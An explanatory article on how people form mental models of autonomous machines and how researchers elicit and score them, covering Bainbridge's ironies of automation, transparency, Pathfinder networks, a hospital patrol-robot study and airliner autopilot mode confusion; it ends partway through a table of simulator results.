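# Mental models and transparency of autonomous systems

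## What a mental model of a machine is, and what transparency means

People who supervise an autonomous machine act on a mental model of it, an internal representation that they use to explain what the machine has done and predict what it will do next. Suppose a delivery robot stops halfway down a hospital corridor. Its supervisor (the "operator" in the research literature), watching on a screen, can wait, go and help, switch it off, or tell it to carry on. If the robot has paused for a trolley and will move once the way is clear, waiting is right. If it has lost track of its position, waiting may leave it blocking the corridor for an hour. If a failing sensor means it can't detect people on one side, telling it to carry on could drive it into someone. The robot looks the same on the screen in each case, so the choice depends heavily on what the supervisor believes about why it stopped.

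Psychologists use the term "mental model" in two related ways. Philip Johnson-Laird, whose 1983 book *Mental Models* challenged the view that people reason by formal logic, uses it for a model the mind builds on the spot. According to his *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), reasoning depends on envisaging the possibilities that fit a starting point such as a perception, a set of assertions or a memory. The operator of the stopped robot, for example, has three possibilities to consider. Each model stands for one possibility, and its structure mirrors that of the situation, as a blueprint mirrors a building. *What are mental models?*, a summary on the theory's research website, says that inferences become slower and more error-prone as the number of possibilities rises, and that the typical error is to overlook one.

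In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman studied what people come to believe about a device by using it, and how they revise those beliefs until they get workable results. He watched people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem. Only one type of calculator needed two presses to clear everything, but people also did this on the types that needed no clearing before a new problem. The habit took little effort and worked on every machine, so they didn't have to remember which ones needed it. Norman concluded that people's mental models are incomplete, hard to work through in the head and easily forgotten, and that people tend to confuse similar devices.

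Norman also distinguished the device, *t*, from an accurate account of it that a designer or teacher might give, C(*t*), and from the user's own model, M(*t*). Researchers cannot inspect M(*t*) directly, so they work with C(M(*t*)), their model of the user's model. This is why eliciting and scoring users' beliefs requires its own methods.

The two usages are reasonably compatible. In *Mental Models, Psychology of*, Gentner (2002) describes Johnson-Laird's models as temporary representations in working memory and contrasts them with long-term knowledge of how things behave. She also cites evidence that this long-term knowledge shapes the temporary models. The operator, for example, uses long-term beliefs about the robot to form a temporary model of what might have happened in the corridor this time.

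### Functional and structural models

A person with a functional model knows what a machine does and how to use it. A person with a structural model also knows how and why it works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, give the example of a computer user who believes that the machine remembers typing only after someone presses "save". That user can correctly predict that switching off without saving will lose the work, despite knowing nothing about memory or disks. For the delivery robot, a functional model might be "it stops for people and restarts when they have gone". A structural model might add that the robot matches its laser readings against a stored map and halts when the match is poor.

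An incomplete mental model can be useful because prediction only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik made this point in 1943, in the earliest modern version of the theory. Craik thought that the mind runs small-scale models of the world faster than real time, so that people can anticipate events. His example, as *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts, was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that forecast tides although nothing in it looked like the earth, the moon or the sea. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. People don't need to understand the thermodynamics of refrigeration to work a refrigerator's controls, but their model must let them simulate what would happen if the inputs changed.

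A mental model needs to include the few structural facts that determine the behavior in question. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) described a refrigerator he owned, which had two controls labelled "freezer" and "fresh food". The labels suggested that each control worked on its own compartment, but the two interacted. Norman suspected that the machine had a single thermostat and a single cooling mechanism, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. An owner who knew this could have used the controls without knowing any thermodynamics.

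A wrong model can also survive for years. Gentner recounts interviews in which Kempton found two common beliefs about home heating. Some people treated the thermostat as a valve, like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others knew that it sets a target temperature and that the furnace runs at a constant rate until the house gets there, which is correct for most household systems. Kempton then looked at thermostat records from real homes. Some families changed the setting twice a day, as the target model implies, while others adjusted it constantly and pushed it to extremes, an expensive habit that follows from the valve model. (The records show settings rather than beliefs, so the match is indirect.)

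The case for structural knowledge is strongest when something breaks. In an experiment by Kieras and Bovair that Gentner cites, people who had a causal model of a simulated device operated it more accurately and diagnosed its malfunctions better than people who had learned only the procedure. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues ran a similar test using a music recommender and 62 participants, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on using the recommender, and half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar. That half scored higher on comprehension questions on the first day and after five days of using the system at home. Across the study, the people whose understanding improved most were also more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. This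 is a correlation, and a poor playlist is a minor failure, but the experiment shows that lay people can learn some of the structure of a learning system in half an hour.

### How a model forms, and why rare conditions seldom correct it

An operator forms a mental model in a loop. They notice a cue (the robot slows near a doorway), build a representation (it slows for doors), predict from it (it will slow at the next one) and compare the prediction with what happens. Any of these steps can go wrong. Norman's refrigerator took 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, and by then its owner had forgotten the adjustment, so he never really made the comparison. People may also make the comparison but explain away the mismatch. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) cite a study by Tullio and others of a system that predicted whether office workers were free for an interruption. Users often tried to fit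 contradictory evidence into the model they already had.

People may therefore learn less from use alone than one would expect. In the music study, neither group's average comprehension score changed significantly over the five days of use. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a set of teaching notes, also describes structural models as hard to acquire from use alone.

Rare conditions make these problems worse, because operators get few chances to correct their models. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator watches 40 robot trips per shift and that one trip in a thousand ends in a sensor fault. The operator will see about one fault every 25 shifts. If there are four equally common kinds of fault, each calling for a different response, the operator will see a given kind about once in 100 shifts. The thousands of ordinary trips don't help the operator tell a good model from a bad one that makes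 the same predictions under ordinary conditions. People who hold the valve theory of heating, for example, see the house warm up after they raise the setting, just as they expected. Gentner also notes that as people get used to a system, they stop simulating it and simply recall how things turned out before. This doesn't help with a fault they have never met, because they have no earlier outcome to recall.

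Engineers use the phrase "off-nominal conditions" for situations outside normal operation: faults, bad sensor data, wrong advice from the machine, and circumstances that its designers did not foresee. How well an operator copes with them depends on both the operator's mental model and situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. An operator with an excellent mental model knows how the robot tends to behave, but can still have a poor idea of what is going on in the corridor after ten minutes of looking at another screen. Critics point out that investigators sometimes infer lost awareness from a wrong response and then use the lost awareness to explain that same response. Avoiding this circular reasoning requires a separate measurement of awareness.

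Reliance is the resulting behavior of acting on a machine's output or leaving the machine in control. It can be too high, as when an operator stops checking and misses a failure, which researchers call complacency. It can also be too low. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on robots that share control with people, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) note that operators who do not trust a robot will not delegate to it, however capable it is.

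### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic account of why abnormal conditions fall to the people least prepared for them. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes from Bainbridge the idea of an irony as a solution that makes its problem bigger. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the automation, and take over when it fails. The operator then has to handle rare, hard cases without the practice that routine work would have provided.

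Bainbridge, writing mainly about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, described how operators who only monitor automation become less able to take over from it. Their manual skill fades. An experienced operator changes a plant's output in a few smooth moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth, and an expert who has only been monitoring may become inexperienced again. Their knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. They also lack a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over from automation in a hurry has no time to do this.

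Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what basis a human monitor should accept or reject the computer's decisions.

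The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment. Bainbridge thought the problem was worse in some systems than in others. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it by itself, as a delivery robot more or less does when it stops, but an aircraft in flight can't. Operators stay in practice at plants with frequent alarms. The most successful systems may need the largest investment in training because they almost never need help. Simulators help up to a point, but no instructor can simulate a fault that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for such cases instead of fixed responses.

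Another of Bainbridge's recommendations bears on transparency. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when that is not the most efficient way.

### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

That recommendation is for a machine that people can see into. Engineers in other fields use "transparent" to mean nearly the opposite. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call the two meanings "seeing-into" and "seeing-through".

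Human factors research usually uses "transparency" in the seeing-into sense, meaning the degree to which an operator can observe a system's goals, reasoning, limits and expected actions. Alonso and de la Puente describe it as understanding what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. In the seeing-through sense, a system is transparent when the person using it does not notice it. For example, someone handling objects through a remote-controlled arm should feel the objects and not the arm. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer to call the seeing-into sense "apparency", a term coined earlier, to prevent confusion, but it has not replaced "transparency".

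Neither design is always better. Skraaning and colleagues give electronic stability control in cars as a good example of seeing-through. It silently compensates when the tires lose grip during braking or steering, and they see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. A display of its reasoning would presumably distract the driver during a skid. They also warn that showing operators everything about an advanced system would almost certainly overload them. They propose a "translucent box" between the "glass box" of full disclosure and the "black box", which gives operators a useful but limited view inside. They acknowledge that designers have no established guidance for choosing among the three.

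The choice affects which mental models people need. A driver with stability control needs a model of the car and the road, but not of the software. This works as long as the driver never has to intervene. When hidden automation goes wrong, the person in charge has to diagnose a system they have no model of, as happened to the pilots in two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Seeing-through design therefore relies on the automation handling abnormal conditions by itself, while seeing-into design relies on operators absorbing what it shows them in time to use it.

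Designers who choose to show something can show the machine's physical state or its "mental state". Physical state is the simpler option and covers what instruments can report, such as the stopped robot's position, speed, battery level, active mode or fault codes. Mental state covers what the machine takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve, what it plans and how confident it is, though the term does not imply consciousness. For instance, the robot may have classed a parked trolley as a person and be waiting for it to walk away.

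## How a user's mental model is elicited and scored

Researchers elicit a user's mental model by asking the user to describe, draw, rate or predict something, then inferring the model from the responses. They score it by comparing it with a standard, such as the robot's actual behavior or an expert's account of that behavior. For example, a designer who adds the hospital robot's plan to the supervisor's screen can use these methods to test whether the supervisor now understands the robot better.

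The choice of method matters because the same person can do well on one test and badly on another. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) gives two older examples. St-Cyr and Burns found that people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it. Berry and Broadbent found that people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even wrong understanding of it.

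### Interviews, thinking aloud and drawing

Interviews suit beliefs that the researcher can't list in advance. An interviewer might ask a robot's supervisor to describe the main steps the robot goes through and when it might make a bad decision. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they use the system, as Norman's calculator users did. Researchers can also replay a recording of the session and ask people what they were thinking at each point.

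*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used interviews to study how people delegate long tasks to human colleagues and to AI. The researchers analyzed both what participants said and the instructions they wrote. Two researchers independently labelled passages in the recordings and transcripts by theme. Participants gave people open-ended briefs and gave AI rigid, prescriptive ones, which the researchers linked to beliefs about AI's reasoning, agency, knowledge and capacity. The themes describe participants' beliefs but don't establish whether those beliefs are correct. For example, an AI system might do better work from the open-ended brief.

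According to Hoffman and colleagues, transcripts take a long time to analyze, and interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Having to explain a system can correct this, and it also improves the explainer's understanding, so an interview held before a test may raise the participant's score.

Researchers can score a user's account by breaking it into propositions. Hoffman and colleagues do this with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control, in which they count ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations and six propositions (such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed). The researcher then calculates what share of these appears in the user's account. A driver who mentions three of the six propositions scores 50% for completeness. This score doesn't penalize false additions.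 A driver who gives all six propositions but adds that the cruise control detects pedestrians would still score 100%, so a researcher who cares about safety has to count the errors as well.

Researchers can score drawings in the same way. They ask people to sketch a system's parts and how the parts connect, then rewrite each connection as a proposition. Drawings capture more than card sorting, in which people group concepts by similarity. Card sorting reveals little about events or processes. Researchers can also show people an explanation containing deliberate errors and ask them to find the errors. This can expose misconceptions, but only ones the researcher thought to include.

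### Questions with right answers

Questionnaires are quicker to score. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, used three kinds of question. Fact questions test whether people remember what a term means, simulation questions ask what the system would do, and articulation questions ask for an explanation in the person's own words. The researchers warn that multiple-choice tests can overestimate understanding, because people may guess or may recognize an answer they could not have produced. They therefore made six of their nine questions open-ended and included an "I don't know" option in the multiple-choice ones. Two researchers separately marked a tenth of the open answers against a rubric and agreed well enough for one of them to mark the rest.

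Seventy job seekers and human-resources staff used a dashboard showing how fairly a job-matching algorithm treated different groups of candidates. Their median quiz score was about 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Yet 42 of them correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute such as age or gender, and quiz scores did not predict who would succeed. The dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups prominently, so people could find them without knowing what the scores measured. Recording only success at this task would have overstated how well people understood the metrics.

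Prediction tasks come closest to what an operator needs a mental model for. The researcher shows the person a new case, asks what the system will do, and compares the answer with what the system does. Popowski and colleagues used this method for algorithms that rank social media feeds. Some robot researchers use a false-belief test, in which an object moves while the robot can't see it and people predict where the robot will look for it.

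Researchers often also ask people how confident they are. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, people predicted a self-driving car's actions before and after receiving an explanation, and the researchers weighted the scores by confidence, which helps separate knowledge from lucky guesses. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people to justify each prediction.

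A prediction score depends heavily on the choice of cases. Suppose a test of the hospital robot has 20 cases, and in 19 of them the robot stops for a person and restarts once the person has gone. Someone who predicts this every time scores 95%, even if they would misjudge every sensor fault. To learn how operators will cope with off-nominal conditions, researchers have to include far more of these conditions than operators would meet in ordinary work, and report those scores separately.

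Simulator probes test what an operator knows at a particular moment. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1988, the researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions. Questions about a robot might cover where it is, why it has stopped and what it will do next. The researcher can check most answers against the simulator's records. The resulting measure of awareness doesn't depend on how the operator later responds.

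Interrupting the work disrupts it and may teach operators what to watch for. Operators also lose marks if they know where to find a fact on the screen but haven't memorized it. A wrong answer may come from a poor mental model or a lapse of attention.

### Relatedness ratings and Pathfinder networks

Researchers can also study the structure of a mental model without asking anyone to describe it. They ask people to rate how closely each pair of important concepts is related, then compute a network from the ratings. *Measuring mental models* (Rowe and Cooke, 1995) compared this method with thinking aloud, drawing, and a "laddering" interview in which people listed a system's components and connections from memory. It checked how well each method predicted performance on a troubleshooting task. Three of the four did. The laddering interview and the ratings predicted performance independently,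 so each captured something the other missed.

The usual way to compute the network is a procedure called Pathfinder. It first treats ratings as distances, so that closely related concepts are a short distance apart. It then compares the direct link between two concepts with every detour through other concepts, and drops the direct link if a detour is shorter. The length of a path with *k* links is

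W = (w₁ʳ + w₂ʳ + … + wₖʳ)^(1/r)

where each *w* is the length of one link and *r* is a number that the researcher chooses. When *r* is 1, the formula adds up the links. As *r* grows, the longest link counts for more and more, and when *r* is infinite, the path is exactly as long as its longest link. Most researchers use the infinite setting because it leaves the fewest links. A further setting, *q*, limits how many links a detour may have. Researchers usually set it to one less than the number of concepts, which allows every possible detour.

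Suppose a supervisor's ratings put the robot's camera (A) at distance 1 from person detection (B), person detection at distance 2 from stopping (C), and the camera at distance 4 from stopping. The path from A to C through B has length 2, the length of its longest link. This is shorter than the direct distance of 4, so Pathfinder drops the link AC. The remaining network links the camera to person detection and person detection to stopping, which is a sensible picture of how the robot works. Adding the links would give the same result, because 3 is also less than 4. If AC were 2.5, adding would keep the link, but the infinite setting would still drop it.

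Researchers measure the similarity of two networks by dividing the number of shared links by the number of distinct links across both. Networks of 10 and 12 links that share 6 have 10 + 12 − 6 = 16 distinct links, so their similarity is 6/16, or 0.375. Scores range from 0 for networks with no links in common to 1 for identical networks.

Researchers also check whether a person's ratings are consistent with each other. Someone who rates A as close to B, and B as close to C, should not usually rate A as very far from C. Coherence measures this consistency on a scale from −1 to 1, and a value below 0.15 suggests that the person may not understand the concepts well enough to rate them.

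In *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, Politowicz, Sato and colleagues tried the method at NASA for Advanced Air Mobility, a planned form of air transport that would rely on increasingly autonomous aircraft. NASA wanted to know whether the method could detect the effect of a short training session on people's understanding of an autopilot. The participants were 48 undergraduates rather than working operators, and the autopilot was simple and fictitious.

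Everyone read 13 slides, which took about four minutes. The first ten were the same for everyone and covered heading changes, route optimization and collision avoidance. The last three gave the "basic" group background on air mobility, such as its economic impact. The "advanced" group instead read that the autopilot could also change speed and that the other aircraft's color or angle of approach might make collision avoidance fail.

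Participants then rated how closely eight concepts were related, including "landing gear", which neither set of slides had mentioned. Each concept in turn appeared at the center of a target, and participants dragged the other seven into the rings around it, placing more closely related concepts nearer the center. This gave two ratings for each of the 28 pairs, which the researchers averaged. They compared the resulting networks with one they had drawn up from the advanced slides, and also gave everyone a ten-question true/false quiz.

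| Average score | Basic group | Advanced group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers right, out of 10 | 5.33 | 6.33 | Yes |
| Links shared with the expected network | 4.42 | 5.21 | Yes |
| Similarity to the expected network | 0.32 | 0.37 | No (p = 0.087) |
| Similarity to others in the same group | 0.30 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Total links | 10.54 | 11.50 | No |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.37 | No |

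The advanced group had more of the expected links, but its networks were not significantly more similar to the expected network overall. Judging from the averages, the expected network had about eight links. A typical advanced participant had about five of these, and a typical basic participant had between four and five. Both also had about six links that did not belong. The training seems to have added some correct links without removing wrong ones. The advanced group's networks were also more similar to each other, although people can agree on a wrong model too.

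Politowicz and colleagues conclude that Pathfinder can detect a small difference in training. This seems right for groups, but the results are much weaker evidence about individuals. Only 58% of the basic group and 79% of the advanced group reached the coherence threshold, so about 15 of the 48 participants fell below it. Participants' two ratings of the same pair disagreed more than half the time. The basic group's quiz score of 5.33 was barely above the 5 expected from guessing, partly because four questions covered material that only the advanced group had read. The study also had no flying or monitoring task, so it can't show whether people with better networks would handle the autopilot better.

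A link in a Pathfinder network shows that a person thinks two concepts are related, but not how. Two people could produce the same network even if one thinks a steep approach angle makes collision avoidance fail and the other thinks it makes collision avoidance work better.

### Felt and actual understanding of a hospital robot

Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Researchers ask people how well they understand a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings measure subjective understanding, while a test with right answers measures objective understanding. Many studies measure only one of the two, and some use the self-rating in place of a test.

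In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) measured both among 31 nursing staff in the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare facility that mainly serves elderly patients. During a five-week deployment, a robot patrolled the patients' rooms around the clock, entering rooms 7,656 times and travelling more than 78 kilometers. It sent an alert to the staff's phones if it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. When an alert was active, staff could press a button labelled "explain me more".

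The staff answered the same questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, right after it and weekly after that. The questionnaire had six questions about the robot, each with five possible answers. The questions covered, for example, what the robot does after a closed-door alarm and how it detects that a person is standing. After each answer, the staff rated how sure they were and said where their knowledge came from. The researchers converted both correctness and confidence to scores between 0 and 1.

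The researchers also separated the features that a person had had some chance to learn about from those they had not. The tutorial covered the answers to two questions, and working alongside the robot could reveal the answers to two more. The last two questions were about how the robot detected standing people and closed doors, and they counted as learnable only for staff who had requested a relevant explanation.

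| | Felt, learnable | Actual, learnable | Felt, not learnable | Actual, not learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.42 | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| Up to a week of work and at least a month | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.17 |
| Correlation with hours logged in to the app | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The clearest evidence comes from the 19 people who answered both before and after the tutorial. On the features the tutorial explained, both felt and actual understanding rose. On the features it did not explain, felt understanding rose from 0.16 to 0.41, while the change in actual understanding was not statistically significant. Guessing among five answers would score 0.20 on average, so people had become considerably more confident about questions they still answered little better than chance.

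The pattern seems to have continued as people spent more time with the robot. Those who had logged more hours in the app felt they understood the robot better, including features they had no way to learn about, but they scored worse on those features. Gebellí and colleagues had not expected this decline. They suggest that some of the robot's behavior was counterintuitive and that nothing corrected the staff's wrong guesses. The differences between people with up to a week of work and those with at least a month were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant.

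The correlations need some caution because they come from 67 questionnaires that the staff filled in over several weeks, many of them repeat answers from the same people. An average of 15 people answered each round because of holidays and changing shifts. Hours logged in are only a rough measure of use. There were also only six questions, and two of them concerned the same button in the app. The researchers advise comparing the trends in the two scores rather than their levels, since a confidence of 0.5 and a test score of 0.5 don't mean the same thing.

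Even so, the tutorial result shows how people's sense that they understand a system can mislead them. Staff often gave "I guess it" as the source of answers they had rated in the middle of the confidence scale. The researchers think becoming comfortable with a system may raise people's confidence about all of it, including parts they have only imagined. This would be a particular problem for rare faults. A supervisor who feels sure why the robot has stopped is also less likely to press a button for an explanation.

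Other studies have found similar gaps. Verheyden and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the dashboard users' felt and actual understanding (0.26). Felt understanding was more strongly related to prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51), but that familiarity was not significantly related to actual understanding. People seem to have felt they understood the dashboard when it looked familiar.

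Satisfaction with an explanation is also a poor substitute for a test. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits in a series of made-up cases. During practice, a third received useful explanations from an AI agent, such as that people with long lifespans should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits", and the rest received none.

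In the test that followed, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had received empty explanations and 2.9 years for those who had received none. The difference between useful explanations and none was not significant on this measure, but it was significant on the bonuses people earned for accuracy. People were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference between those two groups. However, the test measured what people had learned about benefits rather than about the agent.

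### Measuring how predictable a system feels

How well people feel they understand a system still matters, because it may affect whether they check it, rely on it or ask it for an explanation. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a scale for measuring one part of this feeling, which is how well people feel they can predict what a system will do.

The scale distinguishes two reasons a system might feel unpredictable. People may not have seen enough of its behavior, which more experience can fix, or the behavior may be partly random, which experience can't fix. Someone can know exactly how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll. The scale has two statements about whether people have seen enough, two about whether the system behaves consistently and for reasons they can identify, and two about whether they can predict it overall. People rate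 their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average of the six ratings.

The researchers began with 60 candidate statements, based partly on asking 40 people what understanding or predicting an AI system meant to them. Six experts rated the statements for relevance and clarity. Another 25 people then paraphrased the statements and explained their ratings, which exposed confusing wording. This left 12 statements, which the researchers tested on 200 people and cut to six.

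In that test, people saw examples of a fictional system sorting colored shapes into classes A and B. The five versions differed in the number of examples and in how consistent the system was. If the scale measures what it should, people who see more examples of a more consistent system should give higher ratings. The scale distinguished six of the ten possible pairs of versions. The answers to the six statements were so closely related that the researchers recommend averaging them into a single score, although they keep the three parts for studies that need them.

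Another 200 people used a working system that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It made systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. After seeing 20 examples, people predicted its decisions on new sentences and filled in the scale. Some saw explanations showing how much each word counted, and some used versions with random noise added to the word scores.

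The noise made people's predictions less accurate, but it didn't make the system feel less predictable. Highlighting the important words made the system feel more predictable than showing the same information in a bar chart, but it didn't make people's predictions more accurate. The researchers suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, which they couldn't do with the abstract shapes. If so, an operator may feel able to predict a machine because its task is familiar. For example, a nurse who knows what a fall looks like may assume that the robot detects one the same way.

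Schuff and colleagues also report that the scale predicts how accurate people's predictions are, but this depends on the analysis. The simple correlation was close to zero, at 0.05. In a statistical model that also took account of trust, explanations, noise and other factors, feeling able to predict the system was associated with more accurate predictions, and trusting it with less accurate ones. Because people who found the system predictable also tended to trust it, the result relies on separating the two statistically. A prediction task is still needed to find out whether operators can predict a machine, and the researchers recommend the scale as an addition to such tests. They have not yet validated it on large language models or other opaque systems.

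### Generative and agentic AI

A user's mental model is harder to elicit and score when the system generates text, images or code, or is an "agentic" system that carries out tasks on the user's behalf. In *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal for a conference on intelligent user interfaces, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) note that these systems are opaque and adaptive, and increasingly act across a user's files, applications and the web.

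Their example concerns coding agents, which write and change software. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that the version-control program Git should ignore, and the listed files may contain passwords. A user who believes that a coding agent can't read these files may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. A test on ordinary programming tasks would probably not reveal this belief, because the user could predict the agent's code correctly and still be wrong about which files it reads.

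Right answers are also harder to establish. A generative system may respond differently when given the same request twice, so to test users fairly, researchers may have to ask what it will usually do, or how often it will respond in a given way. An update to the model can also make a previously correct answer wrong. The organizers of the workshop ask how researchers can capture mental models that keep changing as people use a system.

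*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) bases a test on realistic work by using recordings of people's past sessions with a coding agent. Each participant predicted which of three named agents would best handle one of their own sessions, then saw replays of all three, with a simulated version of the participant giving the instructions. For people who normally used Claude Code, the agents were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Participants rated whether the simulated user sounded like them while the agents' names were hidden, and said what they had learned once the names were revealed. This tests people's expectations about an agent on work they know well. But predicting which agent will do best is less specific than predicting a particular action, and it wouldn't catch the mistake about .gitignore.

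Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) observe that interviews, think-aloud studies, prediction tests and drawings rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. Researchers also use "mental model" interchangeably with terms such as "folk theory". Their review of 88 studies, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, found that the type of system and the habits of each research community shaped the choice of method more than theory did. The studies covered analogies and human-like pictures of AI as well as functional and structural models. A user who thinks of a coding agent as a junior colleague may expect it to know that passwords are private, and a quiz about how the software works could easily miss that expectation.

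### Choosing a method

Interviews, think-aloud sessions and drawings are best for finding out what people believe, especially about a new kind of system. The mistaken beliefs they reveal can be used as the wrong options in a later questionnaire, so that it tests misconceptions people have. Questionnaires with right answers work well for checking whether people know specific facts, such as which files an agent can read.

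Relatedness ratings are useful for comparing how two groups organize the same concepts, for instance after different training courses. The NASA results give little reason to use them to certify an individual operator. Prediction tasks are better for that, provided they include the faults and bad data the operator may face. Simulator probes instead measure whether an operator is keeping up with what the machine is doing now.

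Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method. To limit the work, they suggest eliciting mental models from 10 to 12 representative people and checking whether those with better models perform better. If they do, later studies can measure performance alone. This shortcut is risky if those studies measure performance only in routine work.

Self-ratings are most useful when people rate their confidence in each answer on a test, as in the hospital study. An operator who is wrong but unsure will probably look for more information before acting, while one who is wrong and confident may not. Researchers can identify the confident errors only if they record both the answer and the confidence rating.

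## Airline cockpits: autopilot modes and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner's autopilot can fly the same climb in several modes. In one it holds a climb rate the pilot has chosen, and in another it holds an airspeed and climbs at whatever rate that speed allows. Mode confusion happens when the pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode while it is in another. Pilots usually discover this through an automation surprise, which is any behavior of an automated system that its operator's mental model did not predict.

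One cause is that the same input can do different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner on which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle on the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as a descent at 2.5 degrees, so pilots had to check the mode indication to see which they had selected. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree path loses only about 600 feet per minute.

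Modes can also change without a command. An autopilot may switch modes because the aircraft has reached a target altitude, or to prevent an unsafe condition such as flying too slowly. Sarter and Woods think an unnoticed mode change contributed to a 1990 crash at Bangalore. On that aircraft, selecting a lower altitude triggered a mode called OPEN DESCENT if the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target. The engines then went to idle, and the autopilot maintained speed by descending steeply. The pilot probably didn't realize how close the aircraft was to the earlier target. The crew discovered the mode change 10 seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

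### What pilots knew about their flight management systems

Sarter and Woods studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can fly a programmed route automatically. Pilots program the route on a keyboard unit, choose modes on a separate panel, and read the active modes from short labels on a third display.

In a survey of 887 pilots at one airline, 135 (15%) replied. They had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours, yet 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots whom the aircraft had surprised may have been more likely to reply, so their descriptions of incidents are more useful than the 45% figure.

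Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the system had left vertical speed mode because the chosen rate of climb or descent was pushing the airspeed out of range. The rate could then change dramatically without crew action. Another 38 reports concerned the system's calculation of a descent path, which pilots could not picture. In one case, the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending because the crew had not updated the planned cruise altitude after a change of clearance. By the time they worked this out, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots.

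The researchers then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built the flight around the kinds of problems the survey had found, and asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse on questions about less common situations.

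| Task or question | Pilots with a complete answer, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode labels during takeoff | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in a "path" descent | 9 |

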